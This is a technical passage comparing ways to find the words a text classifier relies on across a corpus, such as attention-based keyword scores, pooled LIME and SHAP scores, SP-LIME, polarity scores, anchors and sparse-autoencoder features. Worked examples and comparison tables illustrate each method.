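Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a few attention heads in the later layers. The most important of these gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones, so attention can reveal a shortcut to someone who knows which head to look at. The researchers warn that attention scores alone can mislead. Their method instead measures how much each head pushes the output towards a label and traces that back to the words.

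Pooled keywords would probably miss these names. A name that appears in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews appears in about 75 of them. With Shi and colleagues' smoothing constant of 1,000, such a name can't score above 0.07. If its average weight were 0.3, it would score 0.02, a tenth of the score of "awful" in the example above. Yet swapping in the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. A smaller constant would make such a name easier to find, but it would also let rare misspellings back into the list.

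## What other methods find a classifier's keywords across a corpus?

Shi and colleagues score keywords by combining attention weights with word counts. Other methods pool attribution scores instead of attention weights, read a word's importance directly from the classifier's learned parameters, or use only word counts. A few replace single words with rules or learned features.

### Averaging attribution scores

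LIME and SHAP give each word a positive score if it favours a label and a negative score if it counts against that label. The obvious way to get corpus-level scores is to run either method on every document and average each word's scores. The table shows invented scores for the positive label in restaurant reviews, with four reviews for each word.

| Word | Scores in four reviews | Average | Average of absolute values |
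|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| terrible | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| table | 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

"Cold" favours a positive label when it describes beer and a negative one when it describes soup. These effects cancel, so its average effect is 0, the same as for "table", which has little effect in any review. Averaging the absolute values gives "cold" the same score as "terrible", even though "terrible" always counts against the positive label. Reporting both averages would distinguish the three words, but readers would still have to look at the reviews to find out when "cold" is good.

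According to *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), many common tools average the absolute values. The paper calls the results "makeshift" because local methods were never meant to give a global view of a model. Scott Lundberg co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced SHAP.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared three ways of pooling LIME scores, all of which ignore the sign. If $w_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in document $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of documents in which the word has a score other than zero, the three formulas are

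$$I^{\text{sum}}_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}, \qquad I^{\text{avg}}_j = \frac{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}{n_j}, \qquad I^{\text{hom}}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I^{\text{sum}}_j$$

Ribeiro and colleagues add up a word's scores across the corpus and take the square root, which favours common words. If "the" has an average score of 0.01 in 10,000 documents, it gets √100, or 10. "Awful", with an average of 0.3 in 200 documents, gets √60, or about 7.7.

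The last formula reduces the sum for words that matter under many labels. $H_j$ is the entropy of the word's importance across the predicted labels, which is 0 if all the importance falls under one label and highest if it is spread evenly. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word whose importance is spread evenly therefore scores 0, whereas with two labels its keyword score would only halve. The formula removes "the", but it would also remove "cold" if it mattered equally in positive and negative reviews.

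To test the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in the order of the corpus-level ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They used an LSTM that classified short review sentences with 85% accuracy and a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. Ranking by the sum did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and the first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. The average and the entropy-weighted sum did clearly better than the sum. The average worked slightly better on the sentences, and the entropy-weighted sum worked better on the newsgroups, where a word that is important for one topic can have low scores in posts on the other 19.

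The keyword score still lacks a direct test like this one. However, the test is less independent than it seems, because the words were ranked using the same test documents from which they were later deleted. If a word occurs in only one document, its average is just its LIME score there, so part of the success may be due to the local explanations.

### Choosing documents instead of averaging scores

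Ribeiro and colleagues did not intend the sum as a keyword list. They used it in SP-LIME, a method that picks a few documents whose LIME explanations together cover the important words. A set of documents $V$ has the coverage

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{word } j \text{ appears in some explanation in } V\big]\; I^{\text{sum}}_j$$

Finding the best set of documents would take too long, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage the most. Suppose "awful" has an importance of 5, "boring" and "great" have 4 each, and "plot" has 1.

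| Review | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | awful, boring | 9 | – |
| B | awful, plot | 6 | 1 |
| C | great, plot | 5 | 5 |

SP-LIME chooses review A first. It then chooses C over B, although B has higher coverage than C by itself, because A already covers "awful". This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

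The reader sees whole explanations, including each word's sign and context. For "cold", a good selection might include one review about beer and one about soup, but the formula doesn't ensure this because it counts "cold" as covered after the first review.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use these selections to choose between two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one on the original posts and the other after removing many words that would not generalise, such as those from headers. On held-out posts, the original classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned one 88.6%. On other web pages about religion, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned one 69.0%, so anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that generalised worse.

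The participants, who were not experts in machine learning, saw explanations of up to six words for each of six documents. They were good at identifying the better classifier, and much better when SP-LIME chose the documents than when they were random. In another experiment, people marked words that the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes for each person's line of classifiers. On average, people removed 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents. Accuracy on the web pages improved in both cases, but more with SP-LIME.

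These results show that the explanations helped people find words the classifier shouldn't rely on, when they could recognise those words as irrelevant. Participants judged the words by their knowledge of religion, so they would probably have missed a shortcut that looked relevant, as people might miss "boston" in a business story.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two tests that did not depend on human judgement. In the first, they trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews. Each classifier used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them. In the second, they planted ten artificial features that were linked to the label in the training data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percentage points apart. A simulated user who distrusted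 the planted features chose the better classifier most often with SP-LIME. Its advantage over explaining randomly chosen documents was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues limited each SP-LIME explanation to a few words, which probably kept most common words out. This may explain why SP-LIME succeeded despite the poor results for the sum.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) takes selection further by reducing a large set of local models, such as the linear ones that LIME fits to single documents, to a small "proxy set" that stands in for the original classifier. The method is not specific to text. For restaurant reviews, it could in principle keep one model in which "cold" is positive and another in which it is negative, but readers would need to know which model applies to a new review.

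### Reading a word's importance from the parameters

If a classifier has no encoder, a word enters the attention layer with the same vector in every document. Its contribution to the output is therefore also the same everywhere, and there is nothing to pool. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call this contribution the word's *polarity score*. They study it together with the *attention score*, which is the number that the softmax turns into an attention weight:

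$$s_w = \theta \cdot e_w, \qquad a_w = \frac{q \cdot e_w}{\lambda}$$

Here $e_w$ is the word's vector, $\theta$ the output layer, $q$ the learned query and $\lambda$ a constant the designer chooses. The sign of the polarity score shows which label the word favours.

They prefer attention scores to attention weights because a weight depends on the other words in the text. In the three-word text "is this progress", all three words had negative scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative. If the scores were −1.5, −1.4 and −0.5, for example, "progress" would get 56% of the attention. In a longer text with higher-scoring words, "progress" would get almost none.

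Sun and Lu also worked out when training gives important words high attention scores. During training, the attention score of a word changes at the rate

$$\frac{da_w}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{m\lambda^2}\Big[\lambda\,(q\cdot\theta)\,\pi_w + \lVert q\rVert^2 \rho_w + F_w\Big]$$

where $m$ is the number of training documents. The quantity $\pi_w$ is positive for words that occur mainly in positive documents, negative for words that occur mainly in negative ones, and near zero for neutral words. The quantity $\rho_w$ is positive for both kinds of telling word, because each pushes further towards its label than the document as a whole does. $F_w$ depends on how similar the word vectors are and also tends to raise the attention scores of telling words.

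The last two terms therefore increase attention to both "great" and "awful". The term with $\pi_w$ pushes their attention scores in opposite directions and dominates when $\lambda$ is large. The derivation assumes balanced data in which every word either clearly belongs to one label or is neutral, but the experiments followed the same pattern. On SST, with $\lambda$ at 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. With $\lambda$ at 100, positive words had lower scores than neutral ones.

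Accuracy fell only from 82.2% with $\lambda$ at 10 to 81.2% with $\lambda$ at 100, and the sampling error on the 1,821 test sentences is about 0.9 points. When $\lambda$ is large, the attention weights become nearly equal, so the classifier averages the polarity scores, which stayed large and had the right signs. A keyword list based on attention would have been misleading here, while a list based on polarity scores would still have worked.

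For this kind of classifier, the polarity score is an exact part of the computation, so it needs no further evidence of faithfulness. It is less useful for other classifiers. With an encoder, "cold" has a different hidden state and polarity score at every occurrence, so opposing effects can again cancel when the scores are averaged. The plots also include only words that are strongly linked to one label or barely linked to any, which makes the separation look cleaner than it would with the whole vocabulary.

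### Attention heads as topics

Attention pooled over a corpus can also produce topics. *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention* (Liu, Greene and Dong, 2022) uses two attention layers, much like the Abstraction-Aggregation Network. Each head in the lower layer scores every word in the vocabulary, and its 25 highest-scoring words describe a topic. The upper layer weights the topics in each document. The model used 180 heads for a collection of Microsoft news articles in 15 categories and 30 for short *HuffPost* items in 26 categories.

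They judged the topics by coherence, a measure of how strongly the top words go together in ordinary texts. The averages were 0.58 and 0.56. One topic, which scored 0.76, contained "voter", "impeachment" and "electorate". Another scored 0.61 but mixed "stockholders", "horseshoes" and "mailboxes", and the researchers could only label it "Unknown". A topic that scored 0.38 was easy to recognise as scheduling, with words such as "annual", "weekend" and "morning". Coherence is therefore an uncertain guide to whether a topic makes sense to people, and it doesn't measure whether the topic affects a prediction. The researchers report no test in which they removed a topic or its words.

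Many of the topics include rare names and brands, such as "noxzema" and "iguodala", probably because the method scores each word from its vector, regardless of how often the word occurs. The keyword score's smoothing constant would have removed most of these words.

The classifier was more accurate with word vectors from DistilBERT than with vectors that ignore context, but its topics made much less sense. On the Microsoft articles, its accuracy was 82.82% with DistilBERT vectors and 79.75% with vectors that ignore context, compared with 82.12% for BERT. Liu, Greene and Dong attribute the less sensible topics to contextual vectors already containing information from surrounding words. The same problem makes heat-maps unreliable.

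They also tried to sharpen the topics by penalising heads that spread their attention widely. In the Microsoft articles, the average entropy of a head was 3.17 without the penalty, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 24 words. A moderate penalty cut this to about 9 words and lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 79.0%. A penalty ten times as strong cut it to about one word and lowered accuracy to 72.9%.

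### Finding words that matter in only one corpus

A keyword may be a sensible clue or an accident of the data, and telling the two apart usually requires a person to read the documents. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang et al., 2021) automates part of this work. The method pools the attention from the classification token to each word into a signed score. It then compares the scores across datasets, because a word that matters in only one may be a shortcut. Finally, it replaces suspicious words with synonyms, which should work about as well if the classifier relies on the words' meaning.

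The keywords for film and beauty reviews show why the last step is necessary. "Boring" and "8" are keywords for films but not for beauty products, so a comparison of the two datasets would flag both. Replacing "boring" with "dull" should make little difference to a film review, which suggests that "boring" is a legitimate clue.

Human annotators judged how many of the ten most suspicious words were real shortcuts. The checks raised the number from zero to four on SST-2 and from one to six on Yelp. The method therefore produces a useful shortlist, although about half of it is false alarms. The annotators could only judge whether a word looked like a shortcut, so these figures don't measure how much the classifier relied on it. Comparing datasets also fails when they share a flaw. For example, if reviewers in two collections of film reviews write "8 out of 10", the "8" would look like a genuine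 clue in both.

### Counting words without the classifier

The cheapest keyword lists come from the labelled documents alone. *Pointwise mutual information* compares how often a label occurs among documents that contain a word with how often it occurs overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l) = \ln\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \ln\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The measure is positive if the word makes the label more common and negative if the word makes it rarer. Sun and Lu chose the words in their plots using a simpler measure, the difference between a word's counts under the two labels divided by the sum of those counts, which ranges from −1 to 1.

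Neither measure takes account of how much data there is. A standard test for a proportion does:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents that contain the word, $\hat p$ is the share of them with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. The table applies all three measures to invented counts from 40,000 reviews, half of them negative.

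| Word | Reviews with the word | Negative reviews among them | Difference divided by sum | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 35.8 |
| awfull | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| the | 39,000 | 19,800 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

PMI ranks the misspelling first based on three reviews, while $z$ ranks it last. But $z$ can be high for a common word that barely favors one class. "The" has a $z$ of 3.0, which would usually count as significant, though only 50.8% of the reviews that contain it are negative. With four times as many reviews and the same proportions, its $z$ would be 6.1. In a large corpus, almost any slight imbalance becomes significant, so it helps to check the effect size too.

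*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) argues that for complex language tasks, every simple correlation between a feature and a label is spurious. A single word such as "awful" should give no information about the label, because a reviewer can write "not awful". On this view, $p_0$ is the same for every word, and any large $z$ indicates a flaw in the dataset.

That conflicts with the approach of Wang and colleagues, who would treat "awful" as genuine because it works across datasets. The stricter standard suits someone who wants to know whether a classifier handles negation and sarcasm. It is less helpful for someone who wants to use a classifier on a new kind of review, because it groups "awful" with "boston" even though only "awful" is likely to remain useful.

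Word counts describe the corpus, not the classifier. Anyone can compute them before training, and they are the same for an LSTM, BERT, and a classifier that ignores "awful". They also give no score to a word absent from the training documents, such as "execrable", even if BERT learned in pretraining to treat it much like "awful".

Word counts are still the right baseline for a model explanation. Classifiers learn from the same correlations that the counts measure, so a list based on counts will usually look sensible and overlap with a list based on attention or LIME. A sensible list is therefore no evidence that a method reveals anything about the classifier. One test would be to train two different classifiers on the same documents and measure how much deleting each word changes their predictions. The counts give the same ranking for both classifiers, so an explanation method is worth the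 extra computation only if it predicts which words affect the two classifiers differently.

### Rules, concepts and learned features

None of these word scores can express that "not" and "bad" together favour a positive label. A rule can. The Anchor algorithm looks for a small set of words $A$ that is enough to hold a prediction in place while the rest of the document changes:

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big) \ge \tau$$

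Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original document, $z$ an altered copy and $\tau$ a threshold such as 0.95. If 97% of altered copies that keep "not" and "bad" are still classified as positive, the two words form an anchor. Unlike a heat-map, an anchor specifies how the classifier behaves, though only on the kind of altered copies that the algorithm generates.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* combines explanations of individual predictions, such as anchors, across a dataset to find the words that most affect the classifier's output. These words can suggest what the classifier has learned and which adversarial examples would expose its weaknesses. But reducing anchor rules to single words loses the word combinations that made the rules useful.

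Pooling is also slow, and the paper's purpose is to speed it up. LIME is slow too. Ribeiro and colleagues took just under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest using 5,000 altered copies of the document. At that rate, 40,000 documents would take about 33 hours. The keyword score takes only one run of the classifier per document.

Concepts are broader units, such as the food or the service in a restaurant review. The edited reviews in *CEBaB* show how to measure their effects, but someone has to choose the concepts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its units from the classifier's hidden states. It rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

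$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

Training keeps the sum close to the original hidden state while forcing most of the activations $f_i$ to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. If a linear output layer $\theta$ reads this hidden state, the score divides in the same way:

$$\theta \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(\theta \cdot d_i)$$

Each feature therefore has a signed contribution, and averaging these contributions over all documents with the same predicted label gives the most important features for that label. Suppose one feature is active when a reviewer complains about lukewarm or cold food. If its activation is 2 and $\theta \cdot d_i$ is −0.8, it contributes −1.6. The feature could be active for cold soup and zero for cold beer, whereas a score for the word "cold" can't distinguish the two.

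Features are also easier to test directly than words, because a researcher can set one activation to zero and run the output layer again, while deleting words creates odd texts. But a person usually has to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it, and the name may be wrong, as with the "occupations" in the news classifier. The sum also leaves out part of the hidden state, which may affect the prediction, and an active feature doesn't show which words activated it.

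The formula also makes the signs look more certain than they are. In the 2026 SHAP study, a linear model's weights matched the direction of such features' effects only moderately.

### How the methods compare

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) distinguishes *model-agnostic* methods, which need only a classifier's outputs, from *model-aware* methods, which use its internal structure. Someone who can use a classifier only through a website is limited to model-agnostic methods. The paper also observes that ways of evaluating explanations are not yet mature. The last column of the table reflects this, since almost every method has passed a different kind of test.

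| Method | Access to the classifier | Sign | Context | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword score | Attention weights | None, but a separate score for each label | Lost in pooling | Keywords predict 84–86% of the classifier's labels; no deletion test |
| Averaged LIME scores | Outputs only | Lost if absolute values are averaged | Lost in pooling | Deleting top words has more effect than deleting random ones |
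| SP-LIME | Outputs only | Kept | Kept in the chosen documents | LIME found over 90% of the words used by simple classifiers |
| Polarity score | Word vectors and output layer | Kept | None to lose without an encoder | Exact without an encoder |
| Attention heads as topics | Attention layers | None | Lost in pooling | None; coherence measures plausibility |
| Search for spurious words | Attention weights, with several datasets | Kept | Partly tested with synonyms | Annotators confirmed 4 and 6 of the top 10 |
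| Word–label statistics | None | Kept | Ignored | None; they describe the data |
| Anchor rules | Outputs only | Each rule supports one label | Kept in the rule, lost in word scores | Each rule holds for a set share of altered copies |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Hidden states and output layer | Kept | Can be kept in the feature | Correlation of 0.41 with the direction of measured effects in one study |
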